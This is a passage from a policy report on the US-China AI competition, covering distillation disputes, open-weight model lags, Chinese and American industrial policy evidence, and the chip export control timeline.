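Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released a preview of the first one, o1, in September 2024 and hid most of its step-by-step reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took ten times as much compute to train as R1. Several other laboratories released their own reasoning models within months, and DeepSeek helped the later ones by publishing R1's method and weights.

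R1 is a less clean case than RoseTTAFold, because DeepSeek could use OpenAI's models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting the models' hidden reasoning, as Nathan Lambert recounts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* DeepSeek has said that R1 did not learn from reasoning copied from OpenAI. Others in China did use o1's answers early. A Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of these answers, turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples, and used those to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

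AlphaFold 2 was also cheap to train by today's standards. A university team that knew exactly how OpenAI or Anthropic built its latest model could not afford to reproduce it.

### Papers, people and suppliers

A published paper doesn't guarantee quick imitation. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in May 2020. The Tsinghua University group behind Z.ai released GLM-130B, a model of similar size, 27 months later, in August 2022, according to the company history in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Huawei had a large Chinese-language model within a year, but few teams anywhere had the chips or the conviction to train such models at the time. R1 followed o1 much sooner, even though OpenAI had published far less about o1, probably because many well-equipped laboratories were by then trying to do the same thing.

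Employees who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, but nobody has measured how much time this saves the laboratories that hire them. Epoch AI points out that some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral, while many leave universities, which have little compute, for the richest laboratories. Ten researchers in MacroPolo's sample moved from American institutions to China, but their career records don't show which methods they took with them.

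Companies that supply training data are a newer route for this spread. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model's successful attempts, requires many practice tasks that can be marked automatically. Lambert has heard from many sources that American data companies sell such tasks to Chinese laboratories. If so, a Chinese laboratory could train on some of the same tasks as its American rivals without copying anything from them. Lambert stresses that the size of this market is very uncertain.

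### How far open-weight models trail

Any country with enough suitable chips can run the best open-weight model, so the AI it uses need not lag the frontier by more than that model does.

To measure this lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months. Under a stricter rule, requiring the open-weight model's main score to be higher, it was six months.

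The best open-weight models in this period were Chinese, so they can't have been closer to the frontier than the best of all Chinese models, including closed ones, which trailed by six to seven months in 2026. The open-weight lag looks shorter than that because of the lenient rule. Six months is therefore the better figure to compare with the national estimates. Oddly, the lenient rule also produces a shorter lag when scores are less certain.

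AISI measured the lag in hacking separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then tested them on simulated company networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a hacking index and a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, lenient rule | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
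| General index, lenient rule | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General index, strict rule | Best available, January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test | Best available, September 2026 | About 7 months |

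It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew by a month, while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relied on outside data, found that the general lag had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

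### What distillation transfers

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so a competitor has to train on the models' answers alone.

Distillation helps most early in post-training, according to Lambert in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Developers assemble perhaps a million problems with good worked answers and train the student model to imitate them. This is especially useful when a developer enters an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics, where American laboratories are far ahead. Developers also use strong models for simpler tasks, such as cleaning up data they already have.

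Reinforcement learning comes next, and distillation can't replace it. The student model has to attempt problems itself, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute at this stage. A follower therefore needs its own chips, practice tasks and software, no matter how many of the leader's answers it has collected. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

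The strongest model isn't always the best source of training data for other models. Teams that build open training data have struggled to get better results from the newest models, and sometimes a smaller one works better. A model trained on another's outputs can also surpass it. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. He helped build Olmo, a family of open American models, so he knows the methods first-hand but also has a stake in the reputation of open models.

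Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, based on comparisons of training data and model size, neither of which converts neatly into compute. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so it reduced the text needed by at most a factor of six in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. However, the mini models do much worse on tests of factual recall.

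A threefold saving in compute from distillation would shorten a follower's lag by about four to six months if effective compute at the frontier grows 10- to 30-fold a year. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate that Chinese laboratories, with a tenth of the leader's compute, make up a factor of only 1.4 to 2.6 by all means combined. Either distillation saves less than threefold at the frontier, or Chinese laboratories have less than a tenth of the leader's compute. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic implied an even larger effect, of six to nine months. That would require a three- to sixfold saving if effective compute grows 10-fold a year, and a five- to thirteenfold saving if it grows 30-fold.

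### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method but says these companies broke its terms of service and its ban on use in China. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, according to Just Security.

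Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. The imitation stage of Olmo 3 used 20 billion. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion is enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, so DeepSeek's share could have been useful for a narrow purpose.

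In September, three US security agencies went further and also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes distillation as the core of the six companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times.

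The Reuters review of November 2026 covered more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, where software automated it and specialist workers prepared the data. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers were also training on the outputs of American models.

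These documents are good evidence that the practice is common in China, but weaker evidence about the frontier, because many of the projects trained small models for particular tasks, sometimes with old teacher models. One paper from February 2026 used GPT-4o, which was then almost two years old. According to AsiaOne, in official documents the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

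A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that a frontier model's answers give a student model an efficient start in reasoning, but that Chinese progress would continue without them. *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnected, predicts that losing access to such answers would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for companies such as ByteDance that have plenty of their own data.

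Lambert thinks release schedules explain more. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so Z.ai can keep improving its model while the American companies test theirs. If he is right, the gap is narrow partly for reasons unrelated to the spread of knowledge. He also credits Z.ai's skill and its focus on fewer uses. For GLM-5.3, the company kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and greatly extended the later training, most of which it could not have distilled.

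Hacking offers a rough test of the official view. American companies block many hacking requests, which should make the skill harder to distil. If distillation were the main thing keeping Chinese models close, they should be much further behind in hacking than in general, but the table shows about the same lag for both. Kimi K3 did trail badly in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this with allegations that Moonshot distilled American models, but Moonshot may have given hacking less attention.

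The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that distillation is the main cause. Distillation probably saves a follower months in fields where it has little data of its own, and less time in other fields. American officials and companies may have better private evidence, but they also want tighter restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

### Chinese models in American research and products

Americans learn from Chinese models too. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for five families of open-weight models: Qwen and DeepSeek from China, Llama and Gemma from the United States, and Mistral from France. They assigned each paper to the country with the most authors on it. American and Chinese researchers mentioned the Chinese models at broadly similar rates.

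They then looked at papers with authors from 46 groups of companies, 35 of them American and 11 Chinese. Companies in both countries worked with models from both, and only modestly preferred those from their own country. But a mention in a paper doesn't show that a company uses the model in a product, since researchers often name a model only because they compared it with another.

American patents, by contrast, often mentioned Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the Chinese models but avoid saying so in legal documents. Timing could explain part of the difference, because the US Patent Office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and the Chinese models became popular about two years after ChatGPT did.

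The study also examined GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around four American policy changes between August 2022 and December 2024, three of them export controls. Copying of language-model projects rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among users classed as Chinese, or about one extra copy a week for every seven projects. Among users classed as American, it rose by 0.012. However, Jin and colleagues guessed users' countries from the time of day. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, and if they did not convert it, their Chinese group includes users active at any point in the European working day or during the morning in New York. This is therefore weak evidence that export controls pushed Chinese programmers towards open models.

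Some American companies have openly built on Chinese models. Airbnb runs them, and Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its own model, Inkling. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes this case and notes that Thinking Machines could legally learn from Kimi, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid the equivalent use of GPT or Claude. Because the leading American laboratories have closed their models, other American developers have a reason to depend on Chinese ones.

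### Whether openness gives away a lead

The case against a leader releasing weights is that rivals get a finished model without paying for the experiments and training behind it, and customers can run it without paying the developer. AISI notes that the release is also permanent, since the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

The case for openness is that outsiders improve the model and build on it. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official releases with 1,792 versions that other people adapted from them. In every size class, the best adapted version repeatedly matched or beat the official one on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. Some of this is luck, because the best of many attempts will look good even if most changes do nothing. The improvements are also usually public, so the original developer's rivals can use them.

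Low prices attract users. In AISI's tests, a long hacking run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evidence that openness attracts talent is mostly testimony. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that this makes an open company more attractive to them.

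Releasing models openly seems to suit a follower better than a leader, because a follower has less to give away and needs the attention more. Baidu, which had favoured closed models, opened its ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba has kept several of its strongest recent models closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source "the path forward" in July 2024, but the company released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Moonshot is an exception because it opened K3 when K3 was the best model in China.

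A leader can also release a model weaker than its best. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, two days before it released the closed GPT-5, which scored 150. At the frontier's recent pace, nine points is about eight months of progress. Such a model can win users without giving rivals much they don't already have.

### Whether secrecy has lengthened the lag

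The leading laboratories have become more secretive in stages. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, data and training method. It hid o1's reasoning the next year. Google at first showed users its Gemini models' reasoning, which some early academic work relied on, but later hid it too. Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

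Secrecy has had little clear effect on the measured lag. Chinese developers took 14 months to beat GPT-4, the longest delay on record, which is consistent with secrecy slowing them down. But they followed o1 within about four months, even though OpenAI had hidden the model's reasoning, which was what they most needed to see. Secrecy can't conceal that a method works, and Lambert mentions a recent paper showing that outsiders can recover hidden reasoning by simple means.

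The average lag of open-weight models grew from three months before November 2025 to four in early 2026. In Nelson and Phelps's model, faster progress at the frontier should have shortened the lag, so followers may be absorbing new methods more slowly. But a shortage of compute would have the same effect as secrecy, and a one-month increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

Mythos Preview is a stronger test because Anthropic restricted access to the model itself, which blocks distillation as well as imitation of its published methods. scaling01 forecast that Chinese developers would match it in March 2027. A much longer delay would suggest that keeping a model from the public protects a lead better than keeping its methods secret, unless tighter export controls had slowed Chinese developers over the same period.

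## Evaluations of state support and private capital

A laboratory can read a rival's published methods for free, but it needs money for the chips, electricity and researchers to use them. American laboratories get most of that money from private investors and large technology companies. Chinese laboratories raise much less private money, and the Chinese state has tried to fill part of the gap. Economists have often evaluated state support of this kind, but rarely for AI and almost never for the companies that build frontier models.

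### What the two governments pay for

China's main tool for investing in young companies is the government guidance fund. A government agency usually runs the fund and can veto its investments, while state-owned companies and banks supply part of the money. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found 1,863 of these funds, with $912 billion between them. Most of the funds' investments go through other funds, so the researchers traced the money through up to four layers of ownership. Between 2000 and 2023, about $184 billion reached 9,623 AI firms, broadly defined to include those that described their business as big data, robotics or automation. China has since set up a $138 billion national fund, and Chan (2026) lists robotics among its main targets.

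Local governments also subsidise compute. In July 2025 Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (about $84 million) for vouchers that companies can spend on computing power. That November the Financial Times reported that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips, which need more energy than Nvidia's for the same work. Government agencies buy about $5.6 billion of AI a year.

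The AI Plus plan of August 2025 is mainly about adoption. Its targets for take-up of AI devices and software agents are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past American export controls, especially in semiconductors. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers want AI mostly to raise productivity across the economy. If so, China's lag at the frontier only partly shows whether their policy works.

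The United States supports AI less directly. It pays for university research and buys AI for its armed forces. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories and related projects, plus a 25% tax credit that Congress later raised to 35%. The Trump administration has also taken shares in companies, including about a tenth of Intel in August 2025. OpenAI has proposed giving the government a 5% stake in the company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. CSIS warns that backing individual companies this way could limit competition and waste capital.

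### Police data and facial recognition

The strongest study of Chinese AI policy, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), examines whether access to police surveillance video led facial recognition firms to develop more commercial software. Firms that work for the police get video that they could not buy elsewhere. They may then use it, or algorithms trained on it, in commercial products such as systems that track shoppers.

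Firms that win police contracts may be better than those that don't, so the researchers compared contract winners with each other. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Both kinds of contract bring money, reputation and official connections. If they bring roughly the same amount of each, any extra growth in output after a data-rich contract is the effect of the data.

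Three years after a first contract, allowing for general trends, firms with data-scarce contracts had released 5.8 more commercial products, compared with 7.7 more for firms with data-rich contracts. The data therefore added 1.9 products (95% range roughly 0.8 to 2.9), or about 20% of what a typical firm had made before its contract. The firms also made 2.9 more products for government, so the police work did not crowd out commercial work.

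Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had already made more software, but their output had not been growing faster before the contracts. The result also held for major releases alone. It is harder to apply to language models, because police own most of the useful data for facial recognition, whereas language models learn mainly from text and from practice tasks that developers can write or buy.

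### State venture capital

Beraja, Peng and colleagues found that software output at state-backed AI firms grew by about 500% between the investment and the end of 2023. Output grew more slowly at privately backed firms, but private funds had chosen firms that were already producing about three times as much, and these firms finished with more software in total. A firm that goes from six products to 30, for example, grows more slowly than one that goes from two to 12 (400% against 500%), but adds more than twice as many products.

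Private investors often followed the state. Of the 4,115 AI firms with both kinds of investor, about 71% got state money first. Private funds were more likely to follow when a state fund had picked the firm itself than when the state money came through another fund. This may be because local officials know which firms are promising. But private investors may also take the state's choice as a sign that a firm will have political protection, which is little indication of how good its technology is.

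State money can also deter potential recipients. In *Investing with the Government* (2024), the economists Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked Chinese fund managers to rate profiles of potential investors. They randomly varied details such as government ties and told the managers that their answers would help match them with real investors. The average private manager disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked them most. Fear of political interference seemed to be the main reason. If the best AI companies feel the same way, state funds will tend to back weaker ones, and a simple comparison of companies with and without state funding will understate the benefit of state money.

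The figures on AI firms are descriptive, and Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost. The economist Sabrina Howell produced better evidence on American grants in 2017 by comparing companies that narrowly won research money from the Energy Department with ones that narrowly missed out. A small first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. The two groups were of similar quality, so quality is unlikely to explain the difference.

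Evaluations of Innofund, a Chinese grant programme for small technology firms, reach different results depending on the method. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) describes studies that matched recipients with similar firms and found that recipients had more patents, exports and sales of new products. Other researchers used the programme's internal records to compare firms just above and below the cut-off for a grant, as Howell did. They found no gain in survival, patenting or venture funding. The difference suggests that officials were choosing firms that would have done well anyway.

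### Cash subsidies and Made in China 2025

Companies on China's stock exchanges must disclose the cash subsidies they receive. The total rose from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018, and nearly every company received some. Branstetter, Li and Ren compared these subsidies with productivity, meaning the sales a company gets from a given amount of labour, assets and materials. When a company's subsidy doubled, its productivity was just under 1% lower. Subsidies labelled for research and innovation brought no measurable gain in productivity or even in research spending. Employment rose and then fell back, perhaps because companies hired people to qualify for subsidies.

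Officials may give more money to companies in trouble, which would make subsidies look harmful even if they helped. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive for this reason. Their analysis also leaves out cheap loans, tax breaks and state purchases, which may be worth more than cash.

In 2015 the Chinese government announced Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade ten industries, including information technology and robotics. It never published a list of the companies it supported, so in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, Branstetter and Li (2022) searched annual reports and found 1,120 listed companies that mentioned the plan. They compared manufacturers that mentioned it with other manufacturers, before and after the first mention. The first group received more innovation subsidies, but there was little sign of more research, patents, productivity or profit.

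The study's published version (2024) covers 1,657 manufacturers. SCCEI's *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?* reports that in this version research spending rose relative to sales, but still without clear gains in patents or productivity. Some of the increase may be other expenses relabelled as research. When China offered a tax cut to firms whose research spending passed a threshold, relabelled expenses made up a substantial part of what they reported.

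The comparison companies received just as much subsidy in total, so the study mostly tests whether being part of one particular plan helped, rather than whether state support works in general. It would also miss any benefit that reached a whole industry, such as better suppliers.

Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* looks at whole industries and is more positive. Chinese companies narrowed the gap with foreign ones, and several sectors show signs of parity or leadership, though most still trail in advanced technology. They did best in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market or had no established global leader. AI has the first two features but not the third. Industry-wide progress doesn't show how much the companies would have achieved without the plan.

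### Shipbuilding

China's support for shipbuilding gained it a large share of the world market at a poor return. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, studied the industry from 1998 to 2014. Support reached Chinese shipyards generally, so they couldn't compare supported yards with unsupported ones. They instead modeled how yards decide to open, invest, produce and close, fitted the model to the data, and reran it without the subsidies. Their estimates therefore depend on the model being right.

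An earlier version of the study, Barwick and colleagues' *China's Industrial Policy*, estimated that the policy raised China's world market share by more than 40% and increased the number of new shipyards from 64 to 143. Barwick and colleagues wrote in a 2019 column that most of the money went on attracting these entrants, which they judged wasteful. It left the industry fragmented, with idle yards. Subsidies for production and investment were easier to defend, at least if the goal was market share. Officials later drew up a "white list" of yards to support, but it left out the most efficient ones.

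Local governments may have repeated the mistake with data centres. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle. Small data centres spread across different provinces are of little use for training a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips working together.

Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, argue that most older studies relied on correlations, which are hard to interpret. Newer studies do more to isolate cause and effect, and are on the whole more favourable to industrial policy. But a policy can make an industry grow and still cost more than it is worth. Little of this work covers China, where research on industrial policy is "still in its infancy", according to Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*.

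### American research contracts and chip factories

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on radar, medicines and other military needs. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat used patents to identify which counties received this money and for which technologies. Counties with more wartime funding later patented more, a difference that lasted until at least the 1970s. High-technology companies and jobs also grew there. Because the office favoured places that were already strong, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gross and Sampat had to check that these places had not been pulling ahead before the war.

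*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, examines more recent defence research. Military budgets often rise because of events unrelated to a particular industry's prospects, such as the September 11 attacks. The paper uses such changes to estimate how public funding affects private research across rich countries and among French firms. A 10% increase in public funding raised companies' own research spending by 4.3% in the 2019 version and by 5 to 6% in a later one. Productivity also rose, as did private research in the same industry abroad, so a country's rivals can share in the benefit.

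These results are more encouraging than the Chinese ones, but the American government was paying for research it wanted to use, such as radar, and could tell whether it worked. Most of the Chinese subsidies had no such test. The police contracts, which did have one, show the clearest positive result of the Chinese programmes.

It is too early to judge the CHIPS Act by these methods. TSMC's Arizona factory began making advanced chips in late 2024 and produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025. TSMC had announced the factory in May 2020, two years before the Act, but it was counting on subsidies and later expanded the project. Intel won a grant of up to $7.9 billion but still delayed its Ohio factories until at least 2030. American laboratories could already buy TSMC's chips from Taiwan, so the Act has so far done more to protect the American lead from a war or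 blockade than to extend it.

### The gap in private capital

In 2025 private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The ratio is 23 to one, far wider than the sevenfold gap in computing power. But the Chinese figure leaves out several large sources of money:

- **Guidance funds.** If all $184 billion of their AI investment up to 2023 had come after 2014, it would average about $20 billion a year. Adding that to the private figure would cut the ratio to about nine to one.
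- **Large companies' own spending.** Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year. This is more than all the private investment in the Chinese figure.
- **Parent companies and stock markets.** DeepSeek's money came at first from its founder's hedge fund. MiniMax and Z.ai have raised money by listing in Hong Kong.

The American figure also leaves out corporate spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. That averages about $160 billion each, nine times Alibaba's yearly rate. The true ratio is probably closer to ten to one than to 23 to one, though the guidance-fund data is based on a much looser definition of AI.

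Private money seems to produce inventions. In 1979 the US government made clear that pension funds could invest in venture capital, and much more money became available. Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner used this change in a 2000 study, which estimated that a dollar of venture capital led to about three times as many patents as a dollar of ordinary company research. The start-ups they studied needed far less money than a frontier laboratory, which may spend billions of dollars on chips before it makes a profit.

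Stock markets help explain why American companies can spend so much, because a highly valued company can raise a lot of money by selling a small stake. CSIS calculates that in January 2026 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, about 27% of Nvidia's value. The American advantage could disappear quickly if investors lost faith in AI, and an American laboratory with large orders for chips would be in trouble. China's technology companies are less exposed to that risk but have faced greater political risk.

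### The crackdown on technology companies

In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, from selling shares worth more than $34 billion. Over the next two years, they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, and banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. Alibaba's market value fell by well over $500 billion between October 2020 and October 2022.

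China's crackdown on online platforms is the closest thing to a natural experiment on open markets in the country. *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (2024), by Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol and colleagues, compares industries affected by new competition rules for platforms with unaffected ones. It finds that venture investment and the entry of new firms fell in the affected industries. Other measures, such as stricter data rules, hit many of the same industries at about the same time, so the competition rules may not have caused the whole decline.

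The Financial Times reported more dramatic figures in 2024, with the number of new Chinese start-ups falling from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The true fall was almost certainly smaller, because the numbers came from IT Juzi, a database that often adds a start-up only when it raises money, which can be years after it opens. The decline began before the crackdown, and pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and the withdrawal of American investors followed in later years.

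The damage from China's crackdown on technology companies is hard to see in frontier AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, just after the worst of it. Officials had aimed the crackdown mainly at consumer internet companies while still encouraging work on chips and AI, so it may have pushed some engineers and investors towards those fields. But Alibaba and Tencent became major backers of AI start-ups, and they would have had more to invest if their shares had not collapsed.

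If the crackdown left Chinese laboratories with half the compute they would otherwise have had, it would have added two and a half to three and a half months to their lag, assuming effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year. That estimate is probably too high, because American export controls limited what the laboratories could buy with any extra money after October 2022. The crackdown supports Frey's concern about the weak legal protection of Chinese firms, but three years later some of them were within months of the frontier.

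### Whether support reaches the frontier

None of these evaluations measured whether a company or country reached a level of AI capability sooner. Most also covered only a few years:

| Policy | What the researchers measured | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese police contracts | Software products | 3 years |
| Chinese cash subsidies | Productivity, research spending, jobs | 2 years |
| Made in China 2025 | Patents, productivity, research spending, profit | 4 years |
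| Chinese shipbuilding | Market share, entry, investment, returns | About 8 years |
| American wartime research | Patents, companies, jobs | About 30 years |

Counts of software and patents measure capability poorly. Ten shopping apps built on Alibaba's Qwen model add ten times as much to a software count as one excellent model that a laboratory spent a year training, even though the apps don't advance the frontier.

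The facial-recognition firms are an example of state support helping a country lead in the wrong field. Yitu and SenseTime were among the best in the world at recognising faces by the late 2010s. The police had a clear use for that technology, but nobody in government was placing similar orders for chatbots in 2019. When the frontier moved to language models, neither firm became a leading developer, although American sanctions from 2019 may have held them back.

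China's current leading AI companies have very different backers. Z.ai took money from funds linked to several city governments, while Moonshot's early investors were mostly private and DeepSeek relied on its founder. All three have at some point had one of China's best models, so direct state investment doesn't seem necessary to build one. Three companies are too few to tell whether it helps, though, and even the privately funded ones may use subsidised electricity and data centres.

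The effect on the lag would depend on how much extra compute the support bought. If Chinese laboratories had 20% more compute, the lag would shrink by less than a month. Doubling their compute would shorten it by around three months, but no published study shows that subsidies have had an effect close to that size.

### The case for slow effects

Supporters of industrial policy can reply that these studies measure results too soon and in the wrong place. The state may do little to improve any one company's next model but still provide, over 10 or 20 years, the electricity, chips and engineers that every laboratory needs. The long life of the American wartime research centres supports this view. A study of Made in China 2025 that stopped in 2018 could not have found effects that take this long to appear.

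China's largest advantage is in electricity. According to CSIS, China generated 31.7% of the world's electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States. But it built its power stations for the whole economy, and Chinese laboratories are short of chips, not electricity. The advantage will matter much more if they can get enough chips, because American companies are already struggling to find power for new data centres.

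The evidence on chips is harder to interpret. Chan reports that Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had supplied at least 90% before 2023. State money helped the Chinese companies expand, but the US government was also keeping Nvidia, their strongest competitor, out of the market. Their rising share of sales therefore doesn't show that their chips are good enough to win customers from Nvidia.

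Training engineers is the most convincing case for state support. China expanded its universities long before large language models existed, and those universities now train a large share of the world's top AI researchers. Education also takes decades to show results, which fits the argument that state support works slowly. But many of these researchers work in American laboratories, so China's policy has also helped to sustain the American lead.

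Claims about slow effects are difficult to test, because almost any later success could be counted as evidence for them. One fairly clean test would be whether Chinese laboratories would buy Chinese chips if they could get as many Nvidia chips as they wanted. They have not been free to choose, because the US government restricts Nvidia's sales to China, and Chinese customs officials at first blocked the H200 chips that it did allow.

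## Before-and-after evidence on chip export controls

The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, five months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Supporters of the controls cite China's shortage of compute as evidence that they work, while sceptics point out that Chinese developers keep releasing models a few months behind their American competitors.

Both sides could be right about the facts, because controls lengthen a lead only if three things happen in turn. Chinese laboratories have to get fewer or worse chips than they would otherwise have bought. That has to leave them with less compute, even after they smuggle chips, rent them abroad and buy Chinese ones. The shortage then has to delay their models.

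### Four years of changing rules

The controls have become stricter overall, but Washington has loosened them several times:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | The rules extend to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and to more machines | Tighter |
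| December 2024 | The rules extend to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence for the H20, its main chip for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Nvidia says it will get licences for the H20 | Looser |
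| January 2026 | Officials start judging H200 applications case by case instead of presuming refusal | Looser |
| November 2026 | Exporters need licences to supply overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Tighter |

For most of this period, China could still buy Nvidia chips legally, but not the best ones. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

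Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule may also have opened a loophole. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain advanced Nvidia chips without licences. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued guidance that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licences, and said this requirement had applied since 2023. Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips obtained this way.

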